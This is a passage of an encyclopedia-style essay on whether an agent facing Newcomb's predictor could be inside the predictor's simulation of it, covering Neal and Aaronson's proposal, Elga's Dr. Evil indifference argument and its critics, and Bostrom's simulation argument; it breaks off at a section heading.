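# Whether an agent could be located inside a predictor's model of it

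## The predictor, its model and the question of where the agent is

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. One of its best-known disputes concerns an agent facing a predictor, which has already forecast the agent's choice and set the rewards to suit the forecast. Philosophers have mostly argued over whether the agent should care that its choice is evidence of a forecast it can no longer change. A smaller literature starts from how the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor ran a detailed model of the agent, the model may have gone through the agent's whole deliberation, facing what seemed to be the same rewards, and the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the person or the model. If it is the model, its choice will shape a forecast that has not yet been made. Writers who take this reasoning seriously disagree about what a model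 must be like before an agent should give any credence (degree of belief) to being inside it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the choice. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; if it was two-boxing, the predictor left that box empty. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs:

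| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent can be almost sure of $1 million if it learns that it has one-boxed, but of only $1,000 if it learns that it has two-boxed, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The predictor need not be perfect for EDT to recommend this. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that, when the predictor is right three times in four, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

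Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent began to choose, so neither act can alter *p*. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

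One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that a rational person would prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to one-box, though the act itself would still be a mistake. They also compare it to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls medical Newcomb problems, in which a single underlying cause produces both an illness and a liking for some pleasant, harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be evidence of better health but wouldn't improve it. Causal theorists think that turning down the thousand dollars is the same mistake as giving up the habit for the sake of one's health.

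Both camps assume that the agent is facing real money and that the prediction has already been made. The proposal that the agent might instead be inside the predictor's model requires uncertainty about where the agent is, which the payoff table leaves out.

### Uncertainty about who one is

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realizing that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but not that he himself was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this kind of ignorance to having a good map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when in the world one is, rather than about what the world is like.

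Perry could settle the matter by looking in his cart, but looking does not help in some cases where a person has been duplicated. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) adapts one such case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter anaesthetises someone and tosses a fair coin. On tails, she wakes the subject in a white, windowless room. On heads, she makes a thousand copies of the subject and wakes each in an identical white room. Someone who wakes in such a room may know exactly how the experiment works and still be unable to tell which occupant he is, or whether there are any others.

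People disagree about how he should bet on the coin. Many say the odds stay even because the coin was fair, and others say he should favour heads by a thousand to one because heads produces a thousand times as many people in his situation. The first answer has an awkward consequence if the experimenter paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue and leaves one white. Someone who holds that the number of copies makes no difference must then treat a white room as strong evidence for tails, because on heads he would almost certainly have woken in a blue one. Bayes's rule gives odds of a thousand to one for tails, which many people find as hard to accept as thousand-to-one odds for heads. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) defends a narrower claim, that someone who knows he has a duplicate should divide his belief equally between being the original and being the duplicate.

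None of this requires a new theory of choice. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, remarked in 1979 that decision theory can assign probabilities to the positions an agent might occupy in a world much as it assigns them to worlds, with little else changed. A causal decision theorist who is unsure which person she is can therefore work out the effects of her act under each possibility and weigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the difficulty lies in how credences about one's position should change over time.

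### The proposal of Neal and Aaronson

Aaronson and Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, independently applied this to Newcomb's problem. Aaronson dates his idea to about 2002 and published it on his blog in November 2005. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal mentions a paper he wrote on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

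Neal writes that he would find the case for two-boxing convincing if not for a question that philosophers had overlooked, which is how the predictor gets it right. Any part of a person's memory might affect a hard choice, so to forecast such choices with great accuracy, a predictor would need to measure the relevant features of the person's brain and then simulate the person's mental processes on a very powerful computer. Neal then appeals to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulation creates a second conscious being, and the agent cannot know that it is not that being. If it is the simulated agent in the predictor's model, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, but if it is the real agent facing the actual boxes, one-boxing costs it $1,000.

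Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would urge the agent to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, because the predictor may have simulated the agent without the friend. He adds that if the friend is there and understands the situation, the friend will advise taking one box.

Aaronson reaches the same conclusion differently. His blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He then imagines an agent who bases the choice on an obscure memory. The agent recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in the three names, gets 27, and one-boxes because 27 is odd. A predictor who can foresee that must be able to foresee practically anything else about the agent. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with computer science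 problems whose solution would yield the solution to every other problem in their class. A predictor who can do it has a copy of the agent, and so, he asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, "who's to say that you're not 'actually' the simulation?" The agent cannot find out by pinching itself, because the copy would do the same.

Neal's argument requires the model to be conscious, which he infers from functionalism. Aaronson's definition concerns only behaviour, so it would count a model as the agent if it predicted everything the agent does, whatever goes on inside it.

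Neither writer shows that every good predictor must run a full simulation. A reader signing as Wolfgang objected under Aaronson's post that the predictor only has to forecast which box the agent will take, and that modelling a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson answered that the agent *could* base the choice on any memory or feeling. Another reader doubted that people can choose so freely what to base their decisions on. When pressed on how powerful the predictor must be, Aaronson partly conceded the point. He said it must be able to foresee the choice and whatever the choice might be sensitive to, which requires another instance of the agent at least at the moment of choosing. Wolfgang later gave a counterexample in which Aaronson's solution has become famous and the predictor simply checks whether the agent has read it and agrees. Aaronson's argument is strong for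 an agent whose choice depends on stray memories, but much weaker for one who settled on a policy years ago and will follow it without much thought. Neal argues that because Nozick ruled out backward causation, anyone who proposes a highly accurate predictor that does not simulate should give at least a hint of how it works.

The proposal does not introduce backward causation indirectly, either. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who reached the same idea independently, lists the events in order. The predictor scans the real agent and places a simulated one in a mock version of the problem. The simulated agent chooses. The predictor bases its forecast on that choice and fills the real box or leaves it empty, and only then does the real agent choose. Only the simulated agent's choice influences the contents of the box, and neither agent's choice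 influences the other's. Neal commented under the post that milder ignorance of one's place in the world is quite ordinary. A man may know that he descends from someone famous without knowing whether he is the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and nobody thinks that this is a problem for causal decision theory.

This also separates the proposal from theories in which an agent settles its act and the prediction together, for example by choosing the output of a shared computation. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who reasons in Neal's way believes it can influence either the act in front of the boxes or the prediction, but not both.

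### How much credence it takes

Suppose the agent gives credence 0.5 to being the simulated agent. If it is, one-boxing rather than two-boxing makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer, whatever the real agent goes on to do. If it is the real agent, one-boxing makes it $1,000 poorer, whatever the box contains. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This is an ordinary causal calculation in which only the credence is new. It needs no estimate of how the other agent will choose or has chosen.

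Half is far more than the argument requires. Let *q* be the agent's credence that it is the simulated agent. CDT recommends one-boxing when

*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,000.

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q* × 1,001,000 > 1,000, so *q* must exceed 1/1001, or just under 0.1 per cent. An agent can think it unlikely that the predictor simulated it and still have a *q* that exceeds this threshold. For example, if it assigns a 1 per cent probability to having been simulated, and a 50 per cent probability to being the simulated agent if so, then *q* is 0.005, about five times the threshold.

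The threshold is low because the prizes are very unequal. With a large prize of *M* dollars and a visible $1,000, the threshold is 1,000/(*M* + 1,000). If the opaque box holds at most $1,500, the threshold rises to 0.4. An agent who splits its credence evenly between being simulated and being real should still one-box, with an expected gain of $250. An agent who gives only a third of its credence to being simulated should two-box, because one-boxing would lose it about $167 in expectation. Given a reliable predictor, EDT still recommends one-boxing at these stakes, so Neal's argument does not always give the same advice as EDT.

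At the original stakes, then, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the predictor's model is a *location*, meaning a place in the world, real or simulated, that the agent cannot rule out occupying. Someone who denies that it is sets *q* at zero and two-boxes however large the prize, while someone who accepts it will rarely have reason to set *q* as low as one in a thousand. The exact value of *q* begins to matter when the two prizes are close in size.

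### Whose money the simulated agent wants

The calculation counts the real agent's dollars whether the agent deciding is real or simulated, so it assumes that a simulated agent would care how much the real one takes home. Neal explicitly assumes that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one, or perhaps that the agent had always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson treats the assumption as part of the problem, telling a reader that the simulated agent's goal is "by assumption" to maximise the real agent's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail at this assumption, and adds that anyone designing an agent would want to make it care about the real agent's earnings.

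A designer's wishes give a simulated agent no reason to one-box if it doesn't care about the real agent's winnings. A faithful model copies the agent's desires, but a selfish agent's desire is that *I* should be rich, and in the model "I" refers to the model. Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated agent would find on opening the box, and why the predictor would not end the simulation once it had its answer. If the simulated agent places no value on the real agent's winnings, the $1,000,000 drops out of the expected-value calculation while the possible loss of $1,000 remains, so CDT again recommends two-boxing unless the agent is certain that it is the simulation.

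If the simulated agent cares only partly about the real agent, the threshold rises but does not disappear. A simulated agent that values the real agent's dollar at one cent of its own has $10,000 at stake instead of $1,000,000, and the threshold becomes 1/11. Having the agent want the money for charity is the cleaner fix, because an agent who wants a hospital to have the money wants this whether it is real or simulated, so sympathy between the two doesn't matter.

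### Five predictors

Neal and Aaronson both have a rich simulation in mind, but a predictor might forecast equally well by other methods. If it does, one-boxing is equally good news and EDT recommends the same choice. Equal reliability doesn't settle whether the agent could be inside the predictor's model, though, and five cases show how the answer differs between methods.

- A full simulation with the same inputs. The predictor's model goes through the agent's reasoning step by step, with the agent's apparent memories and in front of what appear to be the same boxes. Nothing in its experience marks it off from the real agent.
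- A full simulation that has no experiences. Every step of the reasoning is there and the choice comes out the same, but there is nothing it is like to be the model. A functionalist of Neal's kind will say that no such thing is possible. Others think that a computer could duplicate the workings of a mind without producing one.
- A coarse model. The predictor reproduces only the processes that settle the choice and leaves out the rest, such as the colour of the walls or the memory of the summer camp, when they make no difference to it. This is the sort of model that Wolfgang thought would do.
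- A simulation halted at the choice. The model matches the real agent up to the moment of decision, when the predictor reads off the answer and switches it off. The simulated agent never opens a box.
- A forecast from genes or past records. The predictor has found that people with a certain gene, or a certain history of choices, nearly always one-box, and it looks the agent up. It does not model the agent's reasoning at all. The case resembles the medical ones, in which a common cause lies behind both the act and the outcome. Cooper and colleagues note that if the prediction rests on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any standpoint after the birth, even to an agent who can bind itself long before it sees the boxes.

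## The view that only an indistinguishable duplicate counts

On the strictest view, an agent has reason to wonder whether it is inside a predictor's model only if that model is a full simulation of the agent with the same inputs. An agent should judge where it is by what it can observe, remember and work out, so it should give no credence to being somewhere it can tell it is not. Suppose the experimenter with the white rooms puts every copy in a blue room instead, and tells the subject so in advance. Once the subject sees white walls, he knows he isn't a copy, however many copies there are and however closely their brains resemble his.

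The view therefore requires the real and simulated agents to be in *subjectively indistinguishable* situations, meaning that neither could tell from experience, memory or reasoning which one it is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga worked out what someone in that position should believe, and much of the later debate is about his argument.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

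Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when a message arrives from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone, and he must decide whether to surrender.

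Dr. Evil might have decided in advance to ignore threats to torture a duplicate. He might think that a duplicate's fate doesn't concern him, and that a duplicate who feels sure he is Dr. Evil is simply deluded. Elga thinks this attitude stops being reasonable once the message arrives. Dr. Evil is then sure that he is one of two people in exactly the same state, so he ought to be unsure which one he is, and his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

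Neal and Aaronson's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the Dr. Evil case. By surrendering, Dr. Evil gives up his plans if he is the original and avoids torture if he is the duplicate. Similarly, one-boxing costs the real agent $1,000 and lets the simulated agent fill the box. Dr. Evil's choice is simpler in that he doesn't need to care about anyone else to have a reason to surrender, because if he is the duplicate, the Force will torture *him*.

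Elga uses the case of O'Leary to answer the objection that Dr. Evil can tell who he is because he remembers being Dr. Evil. O'Leary is spending the night in the locked trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't conclude that there wasn't one, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, someone who knows that he never remembers being tickled learns nothing from failing to remember a recent tickle.

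Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as an evil mastermind, and Dr. Evil knows that Dup's memory is misleading. He can still trust his own memory as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, but not as proof that the childhood was his. Elga compares him to a person who has received someone else's memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person can be sure that somebody once held the bear and that it wasn't him.

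### The argument for equal credence

Someone can be unsure and still be 99 per cent confident, so Elga needs a further argument that Dr. Evil should divide his credence equally. His principle, which he calls Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A *centred world* is a possible world with a designated individual and time, and it completely specifies a predicament someone might be in. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and their designated individuals are, at the designated times, in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel the same.

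The indifference principle has to be restricted to a single possible world. Otherwise, if a brain in a vat in some other possible world has experiences like yours, you would have to think you are as likely to be that brain as to be the person you take yourself to be. Elga calls that absurd. Because of the restriction, an agent facing a predictor can't use the principle to work out how likely it is that the predictor ran a simulation. The agent must judge that from what it knows of the predictor, and indifference applies only on the supposition that there was a simulation. It applies even though the simulated agent lived earlier than the real one, since similar centred worlds may differ in their designated times.

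In Elga's first thought experiment, Duplication, researchers duplicate a man named Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The second, Toss and Duplication, adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it and then duplicate Al however it lands. Since the coin does not affect the duplication, Al should be exactly as confident that he is Al as in Duplication. Elga then makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes.

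1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent. He knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
3. On the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails, his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

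Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1*a*, and his credence that he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then requires that

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1,

which holds only if *a* is 1/2.

Elga admits that the third claim is controversial and defends it with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes can conclude that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is what the third claim supposes. Elga argues that this person has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss, so his credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent.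 If he could trust his memories of being Al, he ought to wake up thinking "I made it!", but Al could have foreseen that whoever woke would think this, however the coin landed.

Elga uses the principle to separate two kinds of sceptical worry. Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who, while dusting some brains in vats, notices that all their experiences come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man's worry contradicts nothing he believes about the world, since he already knows about the brains and only wonders whether he is one of them. Elga allows a default bias against the hypothesis that nothing exists except a single deluded brain, even if the evidence can't exclude it, but he allows no such bias in the maintenance man's case. If most of the beings in the man's state are brains in vats, he should be confident that he is one too. An agent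 who learns that a predictor has run an exact simulation of it is in much the same position.

The conclusion leaves Elga uneasy. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own, that would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains that would be tortured unless they surrendered, and Dr. Evil with millions more of his own.

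### Why an accurate simulation must hide what it is

The Force tells Dr. Evil that Dup's experiences match his. An agent in front of Newcomb's boxes has no such assurance about the predictor's model, so it needs some other reason to think a simulated agent would be unable to tell what it was. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* offers one. Suppose the simulated agent sees writing on the wall that says it is the simulation, and the real agent sees writing that says it is real. If both want the real agent to be rich, and both follow CDT, the simulated agent will take one box, so the predictor will put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The real agent will then prove the prediction wrong by taking both boxes, and will leave with $1,001,000. To be accurate, the predictor must keep the simulated agent from finding out that it is simulated.

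Carlsmith therefore sets the agent's credence in being simulated at one half, which gives one-boxing the same $499,500 advantage as before. He also argues that such uncertainty can't rescue CDT in general, but the point about the wall doesn't depend on that.

Labelling a simulation as a simulation makes the prediction less accurate only if the agent acts on what it reads. Someone who promised her mother years ago that she would only ever take one box will take one box whatever is written on the wall, so a predictor could label her simulation without losing accuracy. A selfish simulated agent may read that it is a simulation, see nothing to gain, and take both boxes out of habit, as the real agent would. Accuracy requires the simulated agent's *choice* to match the real one's, and for these agents the choices match even though the experiences don't.

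Carlsmith's examples suggest that an agent's choice can be matched or predicted without an indistinguishable duplicate. He describes a prisoner's dilemma between two near-identical copies, in which each can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. One wears a blue hat and the other a red one, so each knows which it is, but their choices will probably still match because neither is likely to base its decision on the hat. He also allows that a predictor might be accurate only when real money is at stake. People playing for toy money may choose by spinning around with their eyes closed, which a predictor would need a very detailed model to predict, but serious stakes discourage them from choosing that way.

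Even if an agent's experience differs from its duplicate's, the difference may not reveal which one it is. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether the real or the simulated agent gets a red hat. An agent who sees a red hat on its own head knows something that sets it apart from the other agent, but it doesn't know which of the two it is. Elga's definition, which requires the experiences to feel just the same, is therefore stricter than the basic idea requires. A later version of the principle, which Builes (2024) defends in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, applies to any two centred worlds that belong to the same possible world and are both compatible with the agent's evidence. It doesn't mention experience.

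The argument from the wall is most persuasive for an agent who follows CDT, cares about the real agent's winnings and would act differently if it knew whether it was real or simulated. If a simulation of that agent knew it was a simulation, it would be a poor predictor of the real agent's choice. For an agent with a fixed policy, the argument provides almost no evidence about whether a simulation would have the same experiences or would leave out details that never affect the choice.

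### Whether the split has to be even

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that Elga's defence of his third claim is circular. When Al wakes in Coma, he is no longer certain that he is Al, and he has learned that whether he is Al depends on how the coin landed. Whether this should change his credence in heads depends on how confident he already was of being Al. If that earlier credence was *a*, Bayes's rule sets his credence in heads at 0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)], and Elga's third claim sets this expression equal to 0.1. If *a* is 0.9, his credence in heads rises from 10 to 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if *a* is 1/2, which is what Elga wanted to prove.

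Azhar and colleagues still think it reasonable for Al to divide his credence equally, since he has no reason to favour either possibility. They deny only that the thought experiments oblige him to. Elga replied by email that one could accept the third claim as an undefended premise if it is plausible independently of the conclusion. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim plausible on its own. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, criticises Elga's reasoning more sharply, comparing it to the mistake of the game-show contestant who sticks with his first door after the host opens a losing one, though switching would win two times in three.

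Al's "I made it!" gives the third claim some appeal of its own, because it seems odd that the survivor would congratulate himself whichever way the coin lands. But someone who already thinks he is probably Al won't find this odd, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't accept the claim.

Brian Weatherson doubts that Al should have any precise credence. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), he follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for putting a number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks ignorance about who one is resembles the nuclear case, and he would represent it with a range of credences. Al could treat the two possibilities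 alike by giving each the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1.

Weatherson also argues that Al's credence in heads could change without going up or down, so having no reason to move it in one direction is not a reason to leave it unchanged. Suppose Mack picks a horse in a six-horse race by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first she is confident that the probability that Mack rolled a two is one in six. Then she hears him celebrating and learns that he rolled a two if and only if horse number two won. She has no idea how likely that horse was to win, so she no longer has a precise probability for his having rolled a two. Al's credence in heads becomes vague in the same way when he wakes in Coma, because the coin is now tied to the question of who he is.

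Builes answers that a range is no less arbitrary than a number, since there is no reason to prefer 0.317 to 0.753 over 0.292 to 0.819. The least arbitrary range is the widest one, from 0 to 1. But on the usual way of interpreting such ranges, a person who adopts it is no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is in a given one of two rooms. Builes also argues for dividing credence equally. Suppose you and another person have the same evidence, one of you is about to be tortured, and you think you are probably safe. The other person will think the same about himself, so each of you will expect the other to be tortured. If you both divide your credence equally, you will agree about the risk to each of you.

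Weatherson's other main objection is that if there were infinitely many duplicates, each would have to give zero credence to every serial number it might have, while being certain that it has one of them. Builes replies that one can restrict the principle to finite cases, which is enough for any predictor with limited computing power.

### Whether a small credence survives

Most of these objections hardly affect the argument for one-boxing, which at the original stakes requires only a credence above 1/1001 in being the simulated agent. Elga mentions Jim Pryor's suggestion that knowing about the duplication should only partly undermine Al's memories, leaving him slightly more confident in heads than Elga recommends. Al would then be slightly more than half confident of being Al. Under CDT, an agent who is certain that a simulation took place should still one-box even if it is 99 per cent sure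 of being real. How evenly the agent should divide its credence matters more when it doubts that there was a simulation. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor ran one, the argument requires the agent to be almost 10 per cent confident of being the simulated agent, on the supposition that the simulation took place.

An agent whose credence is a range instead of a single value may need a further rule for choosing. Every value from 0.2 to 0.8 favours one-boxing, but a range from 0 to 1 also includes values below the threshold, which favour two-boxing. Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign self-locating credences. If she is right, an agent may still give the simulation enough credence to one-box, but it is not rationally required to.

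The latest challenge would let the agent think it is very unlikely to be the simulated one. It comes from cosmology, where some theories imply that the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and exist for a moment with a random experience. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports Elga's 2025 argument that if a well-supported theory implies that most beings with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, giving equal credence to being each of those beings forces you either to reject the theory or to conclude that you are massively hallucinating. The paper therefore examines a bias against being deceived, which gives each deceived being only a fraction, called the discount factor, of the probability given to an undeceived one in the same world.

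With their illustrative factor of 0.1, an agent sure that it has one simulated duplicate would have a credence of 1/11 that it is the duplicate, if the duplicate counts as deceived. That is far above the threshold, and CDT would recommend two-boxing only if the factor fell below 1/1000. But a bias must be much stronger than that to be useful against Boltzmann brains. If there were a million of them for every ordinary observer with the same evidence, even a factor of one in a million would leave you only half confident of being ordinary. Anyone who relies on such a bias to stay confident about the universe would also be confident enough of being real to take both boxes.

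It isn't obvious that a simulated agent is deceived in the relevant sense. Dogramaci and colleagues describe a person who presses a button marked "red light" and sees a white wall turn red. Her experience doesn't show the wall's true colour, but she isn't fooled. A simulated agent who knows that it may be simulated is somewhat like her. The natural definition, on which someone is deceived when the credences that are rational for them turn out to be inaccurate, would be circular, because the bias is supposed to help determine which credences are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues offer no general account of deception.

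The bias also has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman with her eyes closed knows that the wall in front of her will look red, and thinks there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will be the cause. The lighting can deceive her only once she has looked, so the bias makes her more confident that the lighting is normal after she opens her eyes, even though she already knew exactly what she would see. Dogramaci and colleagues describe these problems without saying whether the bias is justified despite them. Two of them had earlier argued against equal credence, but the group now concedes that two of those arguments rest on questionable assumptions and that the third yields only the sceptical result they already expected.

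### When only one of them can tell

Subjective indistinguishability is not transitive, which makes trouble for Elga's principle. Weatherson imagines a thousand people, an original called Dakota and 999 duplicates, each in a coloured cell. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, in steps too small to see. Each Dakota's cell is indistinguishable from the next one, so by Elga's principle she should think she is equally likely to be in either. Applied from cell to cell, the principle implies that a Dakota who can see that her walls are green must think it just as likely that she is in a red cell.

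Weatherson offers two ways to save the principle of equal credence. One is to deny that neighbouring shades are indistinguishable. The other is to count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. But on either approach, green-room Dakota still can't rule out being in the cell next door. By the same reasoning, an agent may be unable to rule out being in a model that differs from it very slightly, so a model doesn't have to be an exact duplicate to be a location.

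The failure can also be one-sided. A dreamer often can't tell that he is dreaming, though once awake he can usually tell that he isn't. Similarly, a predictor's model might simulate an agent that has no peripheral vision and lacks whatever it would need to notice this. Whenever the simulated agent checks, it judges that everything is normal. The real agent also checks, and it does see the edges of the room. Can the real agent conclude that it isn't in the model?

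Internalists hold that a person's evidence depends only on what is going on inside them. If a deficient copy's experiences differ from the real agent's, they can say that the real agent can tell it isn't the copy, even if the copy can't notice the difference. An internalist who thinks that evidence must be open to checking may hesitate, since the real agent knows that the copy would be just as convinced of being real. If the copy is exact, internalism implies that both agents have the same evidence and should be equally unsure which one they are.

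Externalists hold that evidence can also depend on a person's relation to the world. In Timothy Williamson's version, which Weatherson discusses, a person's evidence depends on what they know. Someone who knows that she has hands has evidence that she isn't a brain in a vat, even if a brain in a vat would feel exactly as she does. An externalist can therefore say that the real agent knows it is facing real boxes, while its exact duplicate in the model does not. The real agent should then give no credence to being simulated, although the simulated agent should be unsure. Builes points out that an externalist can say this and still accept the principle of equal credence, because it only covers possibilities that the agent's evidence leaves open.

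This asymmetry is hard to act on. If each agent followed its own evidence, the real one would take both boxes and the simulated one would take only one, so the predictor would be wrong, as it was when the truth was written on the wall. But an exact simulation goes through the same steps as the real agent and makes the same choice. At least one of them must therefore fail to do what its evidence supports, and no advice could help, since both would apply it in the same way. An externalist may accept this, because they think people can have evidence without being able to tell that they have it.

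Externalism doesn't have to reduce the agent's credence in being simulated to zero, either. A cashier who learns that half the notes in her drawer are forgeries no longer knows that the genuine one in her hand is genuine. Similarly, a real agent who learns that the predictor has run an exact simulation might no longer know that its boxes are real. An agent may also be unsure whether externalism is true. If it gives 1 per cent credence to internalism, and on that supposition would divide its credence equally between being real and being simulated, its overall credence in being simulated is still well above the threshold. It is doubtful, though, whether one may average over theories of evidence in this way. Weatherson thinks that someone who doesn't know whether externalism is true should have a spread of credences instead.

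A deficient model can also be perfectly accurate. The simulated agent without peripheral vision and the real agent both check, conclude that they must be real and take both boxes, though only the real agent is right about being real. Carlsmith's argument from the wall excludes a simulated agent that knows it is simulated and acts on that knowledge, but it allows one that is mistakenly sure of being real. If the predictor uses a model like that, and the real agent can tell that it isn't the simulated one, CDT gives the real agent no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind.

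## The view that only a conscious simulation counts

The simulated agent without peripheral vision lacks one part of the real agent's experience. A predictor's model might have no experience at all, even if it goes through every step of the agent's deliberation and makes the same choice. Some hold that an agent should give no credence to being such a model.

The argument for this view is that the agent knows it is having experiences. If the model has none, the probability that the agent would be having experiences if it were the model is zero, so by Bayes's rule its credence that it is the model must also be zero. This evidence is more secure than the colour of a wall or a memory of childhood. A predictor can deceive a conscious simulated agent with a false wall or a false memory, but a false appearance of having experiences would itself be an experience, so the agent cannot be wrong about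 having them.

Supporters of the simulation proposal often move from saying the model is detailed to saying it is conscious without noticing the step. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues, as Aaronson does, that a reliable predictor must be able to track any process on which the agent might base its choice. That is a reason to think the model must be detailed, but the post then describes the predictor as simulating the agent's consciousness, which needs a further premise. Neal took that premise from functionalism.

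### The assumption in Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known argument with the same premise concerns the whole human population. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilisations like ours survive to acquire enormous computing power, or almost none of those that do are interested in simulating people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that survive, *g* the fraction of survivors that run such simulations, and *N* the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs. The simulated share of all observers with human-type experiences is then

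*fgN* / (*fgN* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand survives, and one survivor in a thousand runs a billion simulations, *fgN* is 1,000 and the share is 99.9 per cent.

The formula counts observers who have experiences, so if simulated people have none, their share is zero however many simulations there are. Bostrom therefore assumes *substrate-independence*, the thesis that a mind does not depend on the material that realises it. He needs only a weak form, that a computer that reproduced the brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would in fact be conscious. He does not assume that this is a necessary truth, or that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a person in every situation. A predictor's model that worked at the level of synapses would satisfy his condition, but the partial model that Wolfgang described to Aaronson might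 not.

Bostrom also needs a principle for getting from the share to a credence. If a fraction *x* of observers with human-type experiences are in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be *x*. Unlike Elga's principle, this one applies to people whose experiences differ. Bostrom compares it to learning that *x*% of the population carries a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. Your credence that you carry it should be *x*%, even though no two carriers have the same experiences. A conscious model could therefore differ from the agent in many ways and still be somewhere the agent might be located, so long as the agent didn't know which differences went with being simulated. But if the DNA left its carriers without any experiences, anyone who wondered whether they carried it could conclude that they didn't.

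### Which simulations would have experiences

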